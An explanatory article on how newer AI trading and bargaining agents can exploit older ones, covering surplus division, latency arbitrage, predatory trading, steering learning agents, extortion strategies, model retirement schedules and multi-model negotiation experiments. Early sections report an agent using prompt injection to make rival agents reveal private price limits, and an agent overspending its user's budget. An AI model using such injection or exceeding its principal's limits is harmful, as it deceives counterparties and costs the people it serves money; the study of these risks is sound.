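# When newer AI agents exploit older ones in shared markets

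## What it means for one market agent to prey on another

A market agent is software that makes offers, trades or sets prices for someone without needing approval for each step. The person or firm it acts for, called its principal, keeps the agent's gains and bears its losses. Some agents follow a few fixed rules, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent. Others run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can haggle in ordinary English. Not all owners replace their agents when a better model comes out, so an agent built in 2024 may bargain with one built in 2026. How much can the newer agent take from the older one, by what means, and who bears the loss?

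Agents already meet, or nearly meet, in several kinds of market. *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a shopping agent can put groceries in a cart and pay for them. The retailer decides whether to let the agent in. Walmart has opened shopping to agents with purchase approvals, while Amazon is trying to block third-party agents (Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). If a shopper approves every purchase, the software is not quite an agent in the sense above, since a person still sees the price before paying. Shops are also putting agents on their own sites to keep customers there (PYMNTS, 2026, *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent*). Where a shop posts one price for everybody, two agents may have little to bargain over.

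Company purchasing leaves more room for one agent to prey on another. Walmart, the shipping group Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators that agree binding contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), though a supplier may still have a person at the other end. In trading, the brokerage app Robinhood has begun offering agents to millions of customers, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). Public, a rival app, lets customers' agents bet on real-world events through the exchange Kalshi, according to Grigera Naón's *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026). The professional traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (2026) are more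 doubtful, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Their doubts concern the new kind of agent; simpler trading algorithms have dealt with one another for decades, and online sellers have long used software that tracks rivals' prices and resets their own.

### One bargain in numbers

Suppose one agent is selling a machine part and another wants to buy it. The seller's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, is 60. The buyer's is 100. The surplus is the gap between them, 40, and any price *p* in that range divides it. The seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. At 80, each side gains 20. At 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5. The buyer's agent has done badly, but its principal is still 5 better off than with no deal.

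Whether the price of 95 resulted from predation depends on how the seller's agent got it. If the agent truthfully mentioned another bidder or waited longer, it only bargained well. But suppose it hid a line of text in its message, and the buyer's agent mistook that line for an instruction and revealed its limit of 100. The seller's agent then asks for 95 and refuses to move. This is predation, which means profiting by causing or using another agent's predictable mistakes rather than by offering better terms. Because the price is the same in both cases, an investigator would need the messages to tell them apart, or some way of knowing what the buyer's agent would have paid without the trick.

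MIT-led researchers ran a contest of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. According to PYMNTS, one of the high performers, Inject+Voss, got opponents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model mistakes for a command. The contest is evidence about tactics, but not about how newer agents fare against older ones.

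A third outcome is a deal that leaves one side worse off than no deal, which here means any price below 60 or above 100. At 105 the seller gains 45 and the buyer loses 5. The total gain is still 40, but 5 of the seller's gain now comes from the buyer's loss. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from research on agents that buy and sell consumer goods. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent negotiated the usual $1,000 price down and bought at $900. If $500 was the buyer's true limit, the purchase left the buyer $400 worse off than buying nothing. Stanford HAI presents this as the agent's failure to keep to its user's constraints, not as a trick by the seller, so a deal can be worse than no deal without any predation.

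Sometimes the two coincide. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, though in that case the predators were people. Other cases fall in a grey area. A seller's agent that accepts a stray offer of 105 has been lucky, but one that seeks out buyers running a particular model because that model tends to overshoot its budget is using a predictable mistake. By the definition above, that is predation, even though the agent deceived nobody.

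Losses inside the range are easy to overlook because each deal still leaves the buyer better off than no deal. But a buyer that pays 95 instead of 80 gives up 15 each time, which adds up to 15,000 over a thousand purchases. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that in future markets, a better agent may be worth more to its user than a better human negotiator is today, because agents can interact so much more often. The paper calls this "high-frequency negotiation".

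### What a newer agent may do better

A newer agent can have any of four advantages, and they work on different parts of the bargain.

A faster agent can exploit a slower one that has already posted a price. Suppose the older agent has a standing offer to sell the part at 80, and news raises the part's market value to 120. The older agent will withdraw the offer within a second, but an agent that reads the news in a tenth of a second can buy first. On exchanges, trading against an out-of-date price before its owner can cancel it is called latency arbitrage. The older agent can lose this way even if it judges the news correctly.

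Better forecasting changes what the reservation price should be. The seller in the example settled on 60 because its agent expected no other buyer to pay more. If the newer agent correctly predicts that the part will sell for 95 next month, a sale at 80 looks to the seller like a gain of 20, but it brings in 15 less than waiting would (ignoring storage costs). The older agent can therefore lose money while staying within its limits, because its reservation price was too low.

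Bargaining skill moves the price between the two limits without changing either limit. It includes knowing what to ask for first, how fast to concede, and when to stop. Preparation helps too. NegoMate, the overall winner of the MIT contest, reasoned through a plan before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

The last advantage is knowing how the other agent responds. Suppose a buyer's agent always opens at 60 and then offers to split the difference. If the seller asks *a*, the price is (60 + *a*)/2, so an ask of 100 gives 80, an even split. A seller's agent that knows the rule can get a lopsided bargain by asking 130 and getting 95, or asking 138 and getting 99. If nobody gave the buyer's agent a hard limit, an ask of 150 gets 105, which is worse for the buyer than no deal. The seller's agent doesn't need to be persuasive to get any of these prices. The buyer's agent here is a fixed agent,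 meaning that the way it responds doesn't change while others study it. This advantage has more to do with age than the other three, since rivals have had longer to study an old agent. If the old agent runs on a publicly available model, they can also rent that model and rehearse against it, though without the principal's private instructions.

New models do not bring all four advantages together. When Google announced that requests for its Gemini 4 Argon model would go to the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, it warned that Carbon can spend more computation on complex tasks and so take longer to answer, according to the copy of the notice in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. An owner who accepts that change might get an agent that bargains better but is slower to withdraw a bad price.

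### Vintage and capability

An agent's vintage is the generation it belongs to, set by when its model or code was made. A capability gap is a difference in skill or speed between two agents in the same market, whatever their vintages. A newer agent is not always more capable, because AI companies sell each generation in several sizes, and a small model released this autumn may well be weaker than a large one released last year. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where AI models haggled on behalf of the company's employees, the stronger and weaker models differed in size but were released around the same time. Such results show the effect of size, and they apply to newer agents facing older ones only to the extent that newer models are stronger at the task.

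An upgrade can also move an agent to a model of a different size. Since December 1, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from its larger line of models, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line. Whether an agent benefits depends on its task. In the Google forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer complained that only a small Gemini 2.5 model from September 2025 handled a particular task reliably, and that the newer Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated 90% of the time on the same task. One complaint is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows how an owner can have good reason to prefer the old one.

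Two agents that run on the same model can still be unequal. Google offers Gemini 4 Neon with four levels of "thinking", which set how much the model reasons before it answers. Principals also give their agents different data and instructions.

### Why old agents stay in service

The most ordinary reason an agent still runs on an older model is that nobody changed its code. A developer can pin an agent to a named version of a model, and the agent keeps that version until someone edits the name or the provider withdraws the version. Developers can instead use an alias, a label that the provider points at its latest release. Google Cloud calls these "auto-updated". In May 2026 Google pointed its "latest" Flash alias at Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved agents using the alias to that model the same day but left pinned agents unchanged.

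Firms pin model versions because a new model may behave differently, and checking takes work. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare outputs, delay and cost before they switch. For an agent that signs supply contracts, that could mean replaying many past negotiations.

The older agent can also be cheaper to run, particularly when the upgrade is a bigger model. The developer in the Google forum found Gemini 3.1 too expensive for the task. Prices can also change after a switch. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 per million units of input text until the end of November 2026 and has cost $4 since. But a new small model is often cheaper than an old large one.

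European Union rules on algorithmic trading require an investment firm to test an algorithm and get approval from a person the firm has designated before deploying or substantially updating it. A firm whose old algorithm still makes money may delay an update to avoid repeating this process.

Blockchains are the extreme case because a smart contract, a program that holds and moves funds on a blockchain such as Ethereum, generally keeps the code its author first put there. If the author routes users through a second contract from the start, the author can later point that contract at new code. Otherwise, the author can only publish a replacement and hope that users switch to it.

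### How providers retire old models

Agents that run on a company's hosted model have an end date set by the company. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, according to *Model deprecations*, its list of current and withdrawn versions. OpenAI publishes a similar schedule, and Google announces changes in its release notes. The companies differ in how much warning they give an agent's owner and in what happens to the agent if the owner does nothing.

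| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice September 30, retired November 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity | GPT-5: notice June 11, shutdown due December 11, 2026 |
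| Google | Varies by model | Some fail, others go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice November 2, rerouted from December 1, 2026 |

The stated minimums are not always reliable. OpenAI's policy promises six months' notice for general models and allows less only for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave GPT-4o users three months, with shutdown due on January 14, 2027. Google wrote on September 18, 2026 that it was not retiring the Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. Six and a half weeks later, it gave notice that it would retire two of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, and by October 8 Google was sending its traffic to a successor.

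Older and newer models still overlap for a long time. The GPT-4o versions now awaiting shutdown are from August and November 2024, so until January an agent can run on one of them while its counterpart runs on GPT-6. The oldest model that Anthropic lists as fully active is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The larger Opus 4.5, released a month later, is due to retire on January 22, 2027.

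When a provider retires a model, requests to it may fail or be redirected to another model, and the two outcomes cause different problems for the owner of a trading agent. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, the automation company Make warned customers that any workflow using them would stop working (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). A trading agent whose requests fail stops making bad deals, but it also stops managing whatever it has already bought. An agent whose requests go to a newer model keeps trading, but its owner may never have tested how it behaves with that model. Some of what rivals had learned about the old agent's habits also stops applying, so a forced upgrade can protect an owner who did not ask for it.

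These deadlines don't apply to an agent that runs on its owner's machines. A firm can keep using its own pricing rules or a downloaded open-weight model for as long as it likes. (An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to run.) A smart contract can stay open for anyone to use after its author has forgotten about it.

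## Theory of what a faster or cleverer trader can take from a fixed one

Economists and computer scientists worked out how a trader can profit from a slower or more predictable one well before language models could negotiate. Their models compare traders that differ in speed, in what they know about each other or in how far ahead they plan. Age is not a factor, so the models apply to newer and older agents only where the newer one has one of these advantages. In some of the models, the trader that never changes profits instead.

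### Sniping a slow market maker

An exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news makes a quote stale (out of date), its owner races to cancel it before another firm can trade against it. Winning that race against the owner is called latency arbitrage, or sniping. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) showed that processing messages this way rewards speed, even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment.

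The model has one asset, whose fair value everybody can see. A market maker offers to sell a unit at *h* above that value and to buy one at *h* below it, where *h* is the half-spread. Investors who need to trade arrive at random, and each pays *h*. Occasionally, news moves the fair value by more than *h*. Whoever trades against the stale quote before the market maker updates it gains the jump minus *h*, and the market maker loses the same amount.

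Suppose *N* firms are equally fast. One makes the market and the other *N* − 1 wait to snipe. After a jump, each of the *N* messages has a 1/*N* chance of arriving first, so a sniper wins the prize one time in *N*, and the market maker loses it the other *N* − 1 times. Any firm can choose either role, so the half-spread settles where both pay the same:

*I* × *h* − ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × *J* × *L*(*h*) = (1/*N*) × *J* × *L*(*h*)

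Here *I* is the number of investor trades per minute and *J* the number of jumps per minute. *L*(*h*) is the average loss per jump to a market maker that never cancels in time, counting jumps smaller than *h* as zero. Moving the sniping loss to the right gives the break-even condition, in which *N* no longer appears:

*I* × *h* = *J* × *L*(*h*)

If each minute brings 10 one-unit investor trades and one jump of 11 cents, then 10*h* = 11 − *h*, so the half-spread *h* is 1 cent. The market maker collects 10 cents a minute from investors, and each race is worth 10 cents to the winner. With five fast firms, the market maker loses four races in five, which costs it 8 cents a minute on average, leaving it 2 cents. Each sniper also earns 2 cents a minute on average. With *N* fast firms, each earns an average of 10/*N* cents a minute in either role.

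Slow firms did not take part in the original model. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) added a case in which a slow firm makes the market at the same 1 cent. Snipers always reach its stale quotes before it does, so it earns 10 cents a minute from investors, loses the same amount to the snipers, and makes no profit. If a fast firm undercuts the slow one to serve the investors while also sniping its quote, the slow firm can remove that extra profit by withdrawing the quote.

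In both cases, the investors pay 10 cents a minute through the spread, and all of it goes to the fast firms. Sniping is the market maker's only expense in this simple model, so without it, competition would push the half-spread to zero. Aquilina and colleagues, who also measured such races on the London Stock Exchange, liken the snipers' profit to a tax on trading.

A slow agent loses its principal money if it quotes too narrow a spread. At a half-spread of 0.5 cents, perhaps set when sniping was rarer, it would collect 5 cents a minute from investors and lose 10.5 to snipers. Widening the half-spread to 2 cents wouldn't protect it either, because another firm would undercut it and take the investors' trades.

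Better forecasting widens the spread in the same way. Suppose that, besides the public jump, there is a second jump of 11 cents each minute, which one trader foresees and trades on before the market maker learns of it. The condition becomes 10*h* = 2(11 − *h*), and the half-spread rises to about 1.8 cents. Ending sniping, for example by collecting orders into frequent batch auctions, would bring the half-spread back to 1 cent, but the better-informed trader would still profit.

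### Selling ahead of a forced seller

Speed matters less when a trader has to sell and others know it. A hedge fund may need cash to meet a lender's demand for more collateral, or an automatic stop-loss order may sell a holding once its price falls to a set level. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled what other large traders do when they foresee such a sale. The price in their model is

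*p* = *μ* − *λ*(*S* − *X*)

where *μ* is the asset's expected final value, *S* is the number of shares in existence and *X* is the number that large traders hold. Long-term investors hold the rest, and the price has to fall by *λ* for each extra share they take.

In their example, *μ* is 140, there are 40 shares, and *λ* is 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each, so the price is 116. One must sell all its shares. The other wants to end up with 10 shares, the most it can hold.

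If the second trader waits for the sale to finish, the price falls from 116 to 108, and the forced seller gets an average of 112 a share, or 896 in all. The second trader then buys 2 shares for 218, and the price settles at 110. But it can do better by selling its own 8 shares alongside the forced seller. The price then falls to 100 before the second trader buys 10 shares, and it settles at 110 again. The forced seller gets only 864. The second trader also receives 864 for its shares and then pays 1,050 for the 10 it buys, so it ends up with the same 10 shares at a net cost of 186 instead of 218.

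The predator gains 32, exactly what the forced seller loses. Long-term investors as a group break even, because they buy on the way down and sell on the way up at the same prices.

Both traders in the example sell at the same speed. Under the same price formula, a predator fast enough to sell all 8 of its shares first would get 112 a share and leave the forced seller with 104, doubling the transfer to 64. So most of the danger to an old trading agent may come from rivals knowing its selling rule, with a speed gap adding to it.

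The predator may also cause the forced sale. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider traders who must sell everything if their wealth drops to a floor, and show that selling by others can push a healthy trader down to it. A rival that had worked out an old agent's stop-loss level could try to push the price down to that level. This would be profitable only if the market was thin and the agent's holding was large compared with what other traders could absorb.

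The paper's evidence from real markets is anecdotal. It cites the Brady Report on the 1987 stock market crash, which blamed part of the fall on "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by institutions following portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices drop. According to the report, aggressive traders sold because they expected more of this selling. Other traders could anticipate these fixed rules, but the institutions using them weren't necessarily slower or less skilled.

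### Steering an agent that learns

Even an agent that learns from its results may learn by a fixed rule, and a rival that knows the rule can plan around it. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied a planner and a learner who play the same game for *T* rounds. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning that in the long run it does about as well per round as the best single action would have done against the same moves by the planner.

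Deng and colleagues measure the planner's success against the Stackelberg value, *V*. This is what the planner would get in one round by announcing a strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and letting the other side choose its best reply. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the planner can get at least

(*V* − *ε*)*T* − *o*(*T*)

for any *ε* above zero, however small, where *o*(*T*) is an amount that becomes negligible next to *T* as the game goes on. The planner only has to repeat nearly the same mix until the learner finds the best reply.

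Many popular learning algorithms allow the planner to get more than this. These are the "mean-based" ones, which nearly always choose whatever has the best total record so far. The table adapts an example from the paper, with the planner's payoff first in each cell and the learner's second. (The 0.01 replaces a small bonus that depends on the learner's algorithm.)

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
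|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is 0. The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would prefer Mid. At exactly half, the planner's gains and losses from Right cancel out.

If the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, the learner settles on Left during the first half. Left's running total climbs to 5, while Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −500. When the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about six rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total takes the whole second half to get back to 0. The planner therefore collects 2 a round almost until the end, about 990 in all.

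The learner finishes with roughly nothing, yet it has almost no regret by the formal definition, because no single column would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 rounds. It would have earned about 500 more by switching to Mid halfway through. A buyer's agent that ranks suppliers by their entire history has a similar weakness, because a supplier can treat it well for months and then cut quality.

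Research on auctions applies more directly to markets. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) report in *No Coin Left Behind* that earlier researchers showed a seller can take nearly the entire surplus from a buyer that bids by some no-regret rules. But Deng and colleagues note that other no-regret rules limit the seller to what it could have earned in a single auction.

These results assume that the planner knows the learner's payoffs, which in a real negotiation would include a private reservation price. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how a planner can learn to steer a no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome through repeated play.

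### Extortion in a repeated game

The planner in the last example had to switch strategies at the right moment. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can also exploit a learner without switching strategies. For example, two firms, X and Y, might exchange goods every week. Each can deliver good quality (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). The table gives X's payoff first and Y's second.

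| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Press and Dyson showed that X can choose a rule that ties the two long-run average scores together, whatever Y does:

*s*(X) − 1 = *χ* × (*s*(Y) − 1)

The 1 is each side's payoff when both defect, and *χ* is the extortion factor. With *χ* at 3, X's gain above 1 is always three times Y's. X needs to remember only the previous round to enforce this. For example, X can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only Y defected, 7/26 after only X defected, and never after both defected.

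As long as X keeps its rule, Y does best by cooperating every time, which gives X an average of 3.73 a round and Y 1.91. Compared with honest trade at 3 each, X gains 0.73 and Y loses 1.09, so their combined score falls by 0.36. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, Press and Dyson let Y adjust its behaviour in small steps that raised its own score. Every run ended with X at its maximum score.

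A longer memory doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers only the last round, any strategy using a longer history gives the same scores as some strategy that uses one round. Remembering more therefore doesn't by itself give a newer agent an advantage over such an opponent. The result applies to one fixed game that the same two players repeat indefinitely, whereas a real supply relationship changes over time.

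### What limits the loss

When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player can protect itself without understanding its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time at random guarantees an average of zero against anyone. A learner without this strategy still has some protection. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis put the planner's total reward in such zero-sum games between two bounds:

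*T* × *V*\* ≤ reward ≤ *T* × *V*\* + regret

*V*\* is the amount per round that the planner can secure against any opponent, and the regret is the learner's own shortfall. With a well-chosen learning speed, regret grows in proportion to the square root of *T*. If the constant of proportionality is 1, regret is 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 units per round. The planner can collect an amount of this order, either while the learner is still giving up bad options or by switching so that the learner always lags behind. Averaged per round, this gain shrinks toward zero as *T* grows.

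Most trade is not zero-sum, since both sides lose if they fail to agree. A stronger kind of learning, called "no-swap-regret" learning, helps in such games. For each action it has used, the learner checks whether a different action would have done better in those rounds. In the 1,000-round example, it would find that Mid beat Right by 1 in nearly every round where it chose Right. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can't get more than *VT* + *o*(*T*) from such a learner, and that the same cap holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions.

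The cap doesn't guarantee a fair share. If a seller can commit to asking 99 from a buyer who would pay up to 100, the buyer's best reply is to accept, and a no-swap-regret buyer may pay 99 every time.

Planning also has a computational limit. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that in some non-zero-sum games no efficient method can come close to the best plan against a mean-based learner, even when the planner knows the learner's exact rule. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. In practice, this result gives the learner little protection, because the hard games are specially built and a planner can profit a good deal without finding the best plan.

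In bargaining, a simpler safeguard is a reservation price that the agent never gives up. If the buyer's agent in the machine-part example refuses every price above 100, even the cleverest seller can take no more than the surplus of 40.

But a price limit protects a trader only if it is right at the moment of the deal. A market maker's quote states the worst price it will accept, and snipers profit when that price is out of date. A forced seller has no reservation price. A stop-loss order reverses this protection by making the agent sell after the price has fallen.

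Competition among predators can reduce their gains. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, each predator wants to buy back before the others do, so they all stop selling sooner. The paper varies the number of traders while keeping their total holdings the same and a third of the traders in distress. By its formulas, the price drops about 3.3 below its final level with two predators, 0.8 with six, and 0.3 with 18. If the predators collude, they can act like a single predator. If healthy traders have enough spare money, they start buying at once instead of preying on the distressed traders.

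Competition among snipers gives investors no such relief. Doubling the number of fast firms from five to ten halves what each one earns, but the half-spread stays at 1 cent because the break-even condition doesn't depend on *N*. In bargaining, the effect of competition depends on the old agent. Two sellers that both know a buyer's limit is 100 may still undercut each other down to 60 if the buyer's agent compares their offers. If the agent deals with whichever seller writes first, adding a second seller makes no difference.

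### When being fixed is an advantage

Suppose an old buyer's agent offers 70 for the part and never offers anything else. A seller who would accept 60 can gain 10 by agreeing or nothing by refusing, and bargaining skill doesn't change that choice. If the seller agrees, the old agent keeps 30 of the 40 surplus. The agent that always splits the difference also follows a fixed rule, but a seller can raise the price by demanding more.

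Stubbornness works only if the seller has no better buyer and realizes that the agent won't move. The offer must also meet the seller's minimum price. If that minimum were 75, there would be no deal, and a surplus of 25 would be lost. Replacing the stubborn agent with one that considers each argument on its merits could lose the advantage, since the seller might then persuade it to pay more. An online shop that rarely changes its prices may benefit in a similar way when faster rivals set their prices around it.

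Extortion depends on the same kind of commitment. Press and Dyson remark that if the extortioner, X, has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch," Y gains nothing by resisting. If X is still watching, Y can refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will lower its demand, although this leaves both worse off in the meantime.

Experiments with people fit this reasoning fairly well. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes other experiments in which people resisted by cooperating much less. The fixed programs still outscored them, but their own scores suffered heavily. These experiments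 pitted people against software, so they can't show how one language model would respond to another's extortion.

Chen and Fu's own theory reverses the roles, so that a fair-minded player stays fixed and an extortioner adapts. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, shows how a fixed player can resist extortion. Over a long game it makes the two average scores equal. If the extortioner, X, also insists on gaining three times as much above 1 as Y does, both conditions can hold only when both score 1, the same as if they had never cooperated. Two extortioners also end up with 1 each, for the same reason. Against tit-for-tat, X then does better by dropping the extortion. Chen and Fu identify several classes of "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner does best by offering an equal split.

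Their result covers only rivals that choose among extortionate strategies, and a rival that can use other strategies may still find a way to exploit an unbending player. One of their unbending strategies, "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. Against a rival that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs in the table, the rival averages 3, the same as it would get from honest trade, while the unbending player averages only 0.5.

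## Experiments in which unequal language models bargain with each other

The results on extortion and steering assume that a player's exact rule is known. Nobody can write down the rule a language model follows when it bargains, so researchers let pairs of models bargain and compare the prices they reach. Several groups have done this since 2025 with models of unequal strength. Most chose models that differed in size or came from different companies, and few set out to compare old models with new ones.

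### An office market with two grades of agent

For Project Deal, Anthropic set up a market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the office messaging system, without consulting the people they represented.

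Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus copies was real, meaning that people later handed over the goods their agents had sold in it. Agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which copy was real only after answering a survey about all four.

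Anthropic assigned Haiku to people at random, so it could separate the effect of the model from differences in people's goods and instructions. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equal.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
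| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median item sold for $12 and the average was about $20, so each price effect is roughly a fifth of the median price and an eighth of the average. Anthropic also ran a narrower test on the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011). Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

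The two price effects also show what happens when one side upgrades before the other. If a seller switches from Haiku to Opus, a buyer that still has Haiku pays $2.68 more. If the buyer then switches too, the price drops by $2.45, ending 23 cents above where it began. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up, as Anthropic's statistical model does.)

The models were assigned at random, but Anthropic estimated the two price effects from 782 completed trades, which were not a random selection. An item counts only in the markets where it sold. Suppose an Opus buyer looks through the listings and bids only where the seller seems keen, while a Haiku buyer bids on the first bike it sees. Opus will pay less on average even if the two haggle equally well. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates might overstate Opus's advantage if Opus found better opportunities. Better searching would still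 save the Opus agent's owner money, but not by outbargaining a weaker agent.

The same caution applies to the most striking result, that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, the buyer's model accounted for $2.45, less than half that gap. Much of the gap may therefore reflect which items those pairs happened to trade.

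Little of this looks like predation, because Opus did not need to work out that it was facing Haiku or study Haiku's habits. Asking only $40 for the ruby would have cost Haiku's owner money with almost any buyer.

### Whether people noticed the weaker agent

Anthropic surveyed participants and asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher for deals made by Opus, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

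In the survey, participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result (p = 0.345). Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage and warns that the same could happen in real markets.

With only 28 people, the ranking test could have detected only a strong preference. At least 20 would have had to favour Opus to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Seventeen did, which is in the direction one would expect if some people did notice. The stakes were also low, since most participants were selling unwanted things for a few dollars each.

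The participants, however, could compare four outcomes side by side. An ordinary customer sees only the price that one agent paid, so they would be even less likely to notice.

### A weaker seller can lose more than a weaker buyer

Project Deal compared two models from one company. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from three developers, with much wider gaps between them. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. They bargained over 50 real products from a list of electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right outcome was no deal.

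The measure of success was the discount from the retail price, which buyers want to be large and sellers want to be small. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-3.5, from the model line behind the original ChatGPT, did worst in both. It closed plenty of sales, but its margins were so thin that most other models made about 9.6 times its total profit, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much.

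Changing the seller's model moved the price much more than changing the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, or $149 on a $1,000 phone. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the choice of buyer made a difference of only 2.6 points, or $26 on the same phone.

The smaller figure helps identify who is responsible for the loss. A seller's agent that gives nearly the same discount to every buyer sells too cheaply even to weak buyers, so the arrival of a stronger buyer isn't why it loses money. Its owner would gain from replacing it even if no buyer ever upgraded.

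Stanford HAI reports that weaker sellers in this study lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equals. Zhu and colleagues measured such losses by taking two agents that both ran DeepSeek-R1 and replacing one with a weaker model, so the strong buyer is the same in both halves of the seller comparison. They used only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The 14% is what a seller's owner would save by upgrading, which may be more than the buyer gained by being strong.

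In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found a similar imbalance in supply contracts. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer that makes a product for 30 a unit negotiates with a shop that sells it for 60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the shop knows whether demand will be high or low.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on both sides, the shop got 37.9% of the surplus. Giving the shop the smaller GPT-5-mini reduced its share to 35.2%. When the buyer had GPT-5-mini and the shop had GPT-5.2 instead, the shop's share rose by roughly 17 points, to about 52%. Using the weaker model therefore reduced the shop's share by less than 3 points and the buyer's by about 14. In Project Deal, by contrast, buyers and sellers gained about equally from the better model.

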